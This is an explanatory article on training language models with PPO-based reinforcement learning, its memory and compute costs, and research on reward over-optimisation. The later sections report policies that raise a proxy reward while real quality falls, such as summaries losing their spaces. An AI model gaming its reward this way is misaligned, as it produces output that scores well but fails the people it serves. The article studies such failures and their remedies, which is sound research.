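# Efficient reinforcement learning for language models and its use with domain reward models

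## How reinforcement learning with PPO works and what it costs (2017–2022)

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a language model after pre-training. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, so the model learns to continue text but not necessarily to answer well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a model that imitates human raters or from checks specific to a field, such as a program's unit tests or a clinician's list of criteria.

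In PPO, the language model being trained is called the *policy* and is treated as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. A *rollout* is one answer sampled from the policy during training. A *reward model* is a second network that developers train to score answers in place of a human rater.

From 2017 to 2022 the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers designed in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to language models, with rewards learned from people's choices between texts. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a continuation. Their summarisation models took 60,000 and mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from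 Human Feedback* that the approach became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. PPO works, but it keeps several large networks in memory at once and has many settings that can be chosen badly. Most of the later, more efficient methods remove or fix one of its parts.

### One prompt, two answers

In a simplified example, the policy answers the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with either "Canberra" (probability 0.4) or "Sydney" (probability 0.6). These probabilities don't indicate which answer the optimiser should favour, so training needs a score for each. Here, a reward model gives "Canberra" 5 and "Sydney" 3.

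The obvious rule is to raise the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its score, but this also reinforces worse answers if their scores are positive. Suppose a single adjustable number, the log-odds of Canberra, controls the policy. Increasing it slightly raises the log-probability of Canberra at a rate of 0.6 and lowers that of Sydney at a rate of 0.4. After multiplying by the scores, a rollout that reads "Canberra" pushes the log-odds up by 3.0 units, while one that reads "Sydney" pushes them down by 1.2, making the worse answer more likely. The average update over many samples is in the right direction (0.4 × 3.0 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.48), but a small batch can move the policy the wrong way.

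The next step is to subtract a *baseline*, the score expected for this prompt before seeing the answer. Here it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. The remainder is the *advantage*, which is +1.2 for Canberra and −0.8 for Sydney. The two pushes become +0.72 and +0.32, so both point the right way. Their average is still 0.48, but their variance falls from about 4.2 to 0.04, a factor of 110.

The step size also needs a limit, because those pushes are correct only at the current probabilities. An optimiser that keeps training on the same few rollouts will keep raising the probability of whichever answer happened to score above the baseline in that batch. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so a large change for the Australia prompt can also damage the answers to other prompts.

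### The policy gradient

The general rule replaces the two answers with all possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$, and $R(x,y)$ for its reward. Training seeks to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The difficulty is that $\theta$ sits inside the distribution from which the answers come. Lambert gives the standard way round this, which uses the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$:

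$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so a batch of rollouts can estimate it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes anyway. Because the formula contains no derivative of $R$, the reward can be a number from any source, including a compiler or a person, which allows the use of rewards specific to a particular field.

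Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ leaves this average unchanged for a simple reason, which is that probabilities sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The argument holds only if the baseline $b$ does not depend on the choice being evaluated. In token-by-token updates, $b$ may depend on the prompt and the tokens already written, but not on the token whose probability is being updated.

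The natural baseline at each token is then the average reward still to come, which is called the value function $V$. Subtracting this value from the reward gives almost the lowest possible variance, according to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). The true value function is unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate it.

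### The InstructGPT recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning on language models, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy. A frozen copy of it serves as the *reference model*, which later training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

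Stage two produced the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training fits it to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

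$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over the pairs. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that it is preferred; a two-point gap raises this to 88%. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting and also saved computation, since each answer needs only one forward pass through the network.

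To measure the accuracy of their reward models, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training set. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error comes from disagreement among people, which a larger network would not remove. The next stage therefore optimises a noisy measure of quality.

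The third stage trained the model with PPO on about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The objective rewards a high score and penalizes distance from the reference model. Its final form also mixes in pre-training updates, because PPO alone had made the model worse at public benchmarks such as SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension. A stronger distance penalty did not fix this. Even at 100 times the default strength, the drop in benchmark performance remained, and the reward fell sharply.

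Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same GPT-3.

### One PPO update from start to finish

To begin an update, the policy samples one answer to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts in InstructGPT), and the software stores the probability the policy gave each token it chose. $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the policy's weights at this point, before the update changes them.

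The reward model then reads the prompt and the complete answer and outputs a single score at the end-of-text token. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's earlier summarisation pipeline from scratch and examined the reward model's scores at other tokens. These were almost always negative and had no valid meaning, because training had used only the score at the final token. A rollout that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. The team gave such rollouts a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling.

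The KL penalty then enters the reward token by token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the charge can too. The reward at token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t=-\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]+\mathbf{1}[t=T]\;r_\phi(x,y)$$

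where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $t$. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference model 0.25 costs 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014 points. One such token is trivial, but a few hundred of them outweigh a clear preference between two answers. The purpose of the charge is to restrain over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score goes on rising while real quality falls.

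The rollout now has a small penalty on each token and one large reward at the end, and the critic helps determine how much credit each token deserves. For each position, it outputs $V(s_t)$, a prediction of the reward still to come given $s_t$, the prompt and the tokens so far. Developers usually initialize the critic as a copy of the reward model and train it to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study that Huang and colleagues reproduced, used a critic whose parameters were fully separate from the policy's. If the two share parameters, the large early updates to the critic can partly destroy the pre-trained policy.

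Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, turns the critic's predictions into one advantage per token. It starts from the surprise at each step, that is, the reward received plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, since the score belongs to the answer as a whole. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the sum looks ahead. Take an answer of three tokens with a final score of 1 and no KL charge, where the critic's prediction stands at 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third:

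| Token | Prediction before it | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

The critic's prediction dropped after the second token, so with λ = 0 the update makes that token less likely. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the same token gets credit because the final result was better than the critic had predicted. Setting λ to 0 assigns credit precisely and with little noise when the critic is accurate, but passes the critic's errors on to the policy when it is not. Setting λ to 1 avoids this bias whatever the critic outputs, but adds noise from everything that happens later in the answer. Huang and colleagues used 0.95, then rescaled the advantages in each batch to zero mean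 and unit variance, a step called *whitening*.

Only now do the weights change. Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and from the second step onward the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. The *importance ratio* corrects for this. It divides the token's probability under the current weights by its stored probability at sampling:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

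On its own the corrected objective, $\rho_t\hat A_t$, puts no limit on the step. The contribution of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, was to clip it:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20%. For "Canberra", which starts at 0.4, this happens at 0.48. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum in the formula makes the rule one-sided. If a token with a positive advantage has become *less* likely, for example because of updates for other tokens, it still contributes its full gradient, which pushes its probability back up. Clipping only removes the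 incentive to move a token's probability further, so updates to the shared weights can still carry it past the boundary.

The clip and the KL penalty both limit changes to the policy, but they measure those changes from different starting points. The clip compares the policy with its own version from a few gradient steps earlier, which is replaced with every batch. The KL penalty limits the total distance the policy moves, because it uses the same frozen reference model throughout the run.

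Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Without any limit on the step the average was −0.39, below the random policy, because of a disastrous result on one task. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 it was 0.82, and with 0.1 and 0.3 it was 0.76 and 0.70. Penalties on the KL divergence between successive policies, the main alternative, reached at most 0.74. The case for some limit is overwhelming on these numbers, and the case for clipping over a well-tuned penalty is much thinner. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the experiment could not settle what would suit a language model with billions of parameters. The 0.2 carried over all the same, as the settings of two language-model projects show:

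| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts over the whole run | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rollouts per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 8 (one pass, minibatches of 64) | 4 (four passes over the full batch) |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 |

### What it costs

Memory is the most visible demand. The usual way to calculate it comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited hardware. In mixed-precision training, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient. Adam, the standard optimiser, needs another 12: 4 bytes each for a 32-bit master copy of the weight, a running average of the gradient and a running estimate of its variance. The total is 16 bytes per trained parameter. A frozen model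 needs only its 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same calculation.

PPO in its full form uses four models. If each has 8 billion parameters, the bill is as follows:

| Model | State | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 16 | 128 GB |
| Critic | trained | 16 | 128 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 16 GB |
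| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 16 GB |
| **Total** | | | **288 GB** |
| **Total without the critic** | | | **160 GB** |

Supervised fine-tuning of the same model needs 128 GB, so PPO uses 2.25 times as much memory. The critic accounts for 128 GB of the extra 160 GB, which helps explain why researchers looked for methods without a critic from 2023 onward.

These totals leave out working memory. Training has to keep activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until the gradient calculation has used them. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, with 32 sequences of a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of them on demand cuts that to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. Generation also needs a cache for the attention keys and values of every token written so far, which grows with the length and number of the rollouts. ZeRO spreads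 the weights, gradients and optimiser state over many processors instead of keeping a full copy on each. This reduces the memory needed per processor, but together the processors must still hold the full 288 GB. Huang and colleagues used a version of ZeRO on machines with eight H100 processors, and for their 6.9-billion-parameter policy they still had to move the reference and reward models to CPU memory.

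The critic's share of the memory depends on its size, which developers can choose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the policy, critic and reward model were equally large, as in the table. InstructGPT paired every policy with a critic and a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even the policy of 175 billion. By the same arithmetic, that policy takes 2,800 GB, its reference model 350 GB and the critic 96 GB, about 3% of the total. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller size because 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for a critic, and would have required much more computation. In their preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally strong policies. The 128 GB saving therefore applies to a critic as large as the policy, and a lab that pairs a very large policy with a small critic has less to gain from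 dropping the critic.

PPO also takes a lot of computation. Each update generates text one token at a time, runs the finished text through the reward, reference and critic networks, and then trains two models. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the PPO stage took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), including the pre-training updates mixed into that stage. This was about 12 times the 4.9 petaflop/s-days used for supervised fine-tuning, but under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

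### Why runs failed

By 2022 practitioners knew of several ways in which PPO could go wrong, and some of the worst involved the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues had warned in 2015 that bias does more harm than noise, because noise averages out with more samples but a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy no matter how much data is used. The policy depends more on the critic when answers are long. With λ at 0.95, the gap between the final reward and the critic's last prediction reaches the first token of a 53-token summary (the length in Huang and colleagues' setup) with a weight of 0.95 to the power 52, or about 7%. The rest of the signal for that token comes through the critic's intermediate predictions. For an answer of a thousand tokens, the direct share is almost zero. The intermediate predictions are least reliable early in a run, because a critic that starts as a copy of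 the reward model inherits that model's meaningless values for unfinished answers. Huang and colleagues still consider this starting point clearly better than a random one.

The scale of the rewards is a less obvious problem. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. But the shift changes the effect of the flat −1 given to an unfinished answer, which is a harsh punishment if typical answers score 5 and a bonus if they score −5. For this reason, both InstructGPT and the summarisation work shifted their reward models so that human-written answers averaged zero. The spread of the scores matters too, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving $\beta$. Reward models also differ in scale. Huang and colleagues trained theirs with four seeds at each size, and the average score on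 the validation data was 2.1 at 1 billion parameters, 0.9 at 2.8 billion and 4.8 at 6.9 billion. At 2.8 billion, the average moved by about 2.4 points from seed to seed. A value of $\beta$ that works with one reward model is a poor guide to what will work with another. The usual remedy is to divide the rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, but when Huang and colleagues tried it, the summaries became shorter and the preference rate dropped.

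*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, its more complicated predecessor, which enforces a hard limit on the KL divergence of each step. Most of PPO's advantage in reward came from small additions to the code that researchers describe as auxiliary or do not describe at all. Published scores may therefore reflect differences in implementation as well as in the algorithms themselves, including in later comparisons between PPO and its successors.

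Huang and colleagues list more than 20 such details for language models. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise the same weights give different probabilities on two passes, and the importance ratio differs from 1 before any learning has happened. Using one token as both the end marker and padding is a common shortcut, but it excludes the end marker from supervised training, so the model often never learns to stop.

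Getting all of this right still did not guarantee a good run. At 1 billion parameters, two runs that differed from the others only in their random seed drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both earned higher reward than the other runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty. But their summaries had lost the spaces between words, and GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred them to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

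## The first measurements of reward over-optimisation (2022–2024)

The two PPO runs whose summaries lost the spaces between words are examples of over-optimisation. Training raised the *proxy reward*, the score it optimises, but lowered real quality. By 2022 developers had often seen this but had hardly measured it, because each point on a curve of real quality requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human raters with a model.

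### A gold model in place of the raters

They used the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the *gold reward*. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Scoring an answer with the gold model takes little compute, so they could track both the proxy and gold scores throughout optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

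The team applied the pressure in two ways. One was PPO with the KL penalty switched off. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

That is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest value the team tried.

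One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The example also shows a limitation of the design, because the gold model scored the pothole definition above the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and they acknowledge that the experiment does not measure how far the gold model departs from what people want.

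### Two curves and where they peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score then follows one of two curves, depending on the method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient in PPO). Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling:

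$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The gold score reaches its maximum at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which a chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. The paper plots the fitted coefficients but doesn't list their values, so the table uses invented round numbers.

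| Method | α | β | Distance d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning, smaller β | 0.5 | 0.15 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.55 | 786 |

With these numbers, the best-of-n curve peaks near n = 1,400, and increasing n to 60,000 lowers the gold score only from 0.75 to 0.70. The two reinforcement learning rows differ more. Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. A small error in the fitted $\beta$ would therefore make the curve a poor guide to when to stop a run.

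The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods that train no reward model, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores.

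### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the peak came later and was higher. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies judges that write out their verdicts, also finds that larger judges are associated with better policies. But it fits six coefficients to 16 configurations, the same learned evaluator both picked and scored the checkpoints, and the paper claims no universal law.

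More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Extra passes over the same data made little difference. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 (guessing gives 0.693). Larger reward models needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, but Gao and colleagues say this may be specific to their set-up, since other internal results contradicted it. They found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data.

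Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the gold score itself. They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons, they prove that the average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

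where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the data term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, no policy can know anything about the others, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

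To test how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the score rose almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$). $\log M$ fitted about as well, at 0.990, so the results for that proxy show very slow growth but do not establish the square root. The tests on the larger proxies, which used noise-free labels, favour the square root. Every increase in $M$ also added new prompts, so the effect of more data cannot be separated from that of more varied prompts. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they do not show whether a policy trained with PPO behaves the same way.

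Policy size affected over-optimisation less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

They also tested KL penalties of various strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending the run early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, widening the gap between them. If this holds generally, the KL penalty used in standard practice can keep a run from going past the peak gold score but can't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be particularly sensitive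 to the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher gold peak. A KL limit tuned for one method is therefore of little use in choosing a limit for the other.

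### Why the gold score falls at all

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both the gold score and the noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score would therefore rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

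Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Most later remedies try to detect answers unlike the training data, or to stop optimisation before the policy produces them.

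### Ensembles, averages and constraints

One approach is to train several reward models and penalise answers on which their scores disagree. Suppose three models score a sound answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an odd one 4.0, 3.5 and −1.0. The odd answer has the higher average, 2.17 to 2.00. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score as the reward, so the sound answer is ahead, 1.9 to −1.0. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of one half, the odd answer's reward falls to −0.36 and the sound one's stays at about 2.0.

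Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules with a gold model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, but the plain average did over-optimise when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In their PPO experiments, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but removing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

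An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. Reward models fine-tuned from the same network on the same comparisons may all have learned to reward length, in which case they will all score a long, bad answer highly. Gao and colleagues had already noted that reward models' outputs correlate substantially. The extra memory an ensemble needs is an easier problem to solve. Two additional frozen reward models of 8 billion parameters each take another 32 GB, by the arithmetic of the previous section. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less memory, a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three separate output layers. Its gold scores held up better than those of ordinary PPO over 15 epochs and three seeds. But the three outputs share nearly all their weights, so they can differ even less than separate models can.

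WARM, a method that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models rather than their scores. Developers fine-tune the models from one pre-trained network and merge them into a single model, so scoring takes no more compute than with one reward model. But the merged model gives only one score, so developers can't use it to measure disagreement between the reward models during training.

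Constrained optimisation leaves the reward model as it is and looks for the right place to stop. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for combinations of several rewards, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a single learned reward model. The developers first run PPO without a KL penalty and plot the gold score against the proxy score. The proxy score at which the gold score peaks, the *proxy point* $r^*$, becomes the target for a second run, which tries to reach it while moving as little as possible:

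$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mu\,\big(r^*-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi]\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The multiplier $\mu$ grows while the average proxy score is below the target and shrinks once the score has passed it, which removes the need to guess a fixed KL coefficient. Finding the target requires a first run that trains past the peak in gold score, collecting gold scores along the way, and a new reward model would presumably need a new search. If Gao and colleagues are right about early stopping, the method finds the existing peak but doesn't raise it.

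### When a KL penalty cannot help

All of this assumes that limiting the KL divergence also limits the damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this depends on how common very large reward errors are. If errors are *light-tailed*, with a probability that falls at least exponentially with their size, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true quality as the KL penalty weakens. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

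A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of worthless answer by a million points, and training raises the probability of such answers from $p$ to $q$ = 1 in 1,000. The average reward rises by 1,000 points, and the KL divergence by roughly $q\log(q/p)$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that an error of size $r$ has probability $r^{-2}$, then $p$ is one in a trillion and the divergence is about 0.02. Even with a KL coefficient of 1,000, compared with InstructGPT's 0.02, the penalty would be only 20 points. The other 99.9% of answers can stay as they were, so the model is essentially unchanged despite its much higher average reward. If the errors are instead exponential, with probability $e^{-r}$, the same change produces a divergence of about 1,000, and a modest coefficient is enough to prevent it.

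Kwa and colleagues then searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the over-optimisation that others had measured in learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues were concerned about future sources of reward, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. A reward based on raw view counts would be vulnerable to this particular problem, but a pass-or-fail test is not, because its score has an upper limit.

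### Reward models that follow the policy

Light tails evidently don't prevent the gold score from falling, which again suggests that unfamiliar answers are the cause. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) likewise attributes over-optimisation to the shift in the distribution of answers, together with uncertainty about the reward, and proposes training the policy against an adversarially chosen reward model. A more direct response is to update the reward model as the policy changes.

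The obvious way to reduce over-optimisation is to collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. In the second row of the table above, four rounds would add 1.24 to a peak of 0.90. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, neither of which they tested. It also leaves out the cost of the labels.

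Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels instead. Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere. Standard training finds the best fit for the answers of the starting policy, and after the first update this is generally no longer the best fit for the answers being scored. Unlimited data would not fix that. So they give each old comparison a weight that reflects how likely the current policy $\pi$ is to produce the same two answers:

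$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is the importance ratio from PPO, applied to a pair of whole answers. It can vary widely because it multiplies the ratios for every token. If the policy has become just 2% more likely to choose each token of two 200-token answers, the pair's weight is about 2,750, and a few such pairs can dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this variation but introduces some bias (a power of 0.1 brings 2,750 down to 2.2). Ackermann and colleagues also retrain only after every few policy updates, because retraining after each one would take too much computation. They report significantly better results than standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and on a chatbot task. The method needs no new labels, but without them it can't supply information about kinds of answer that no rater saw.

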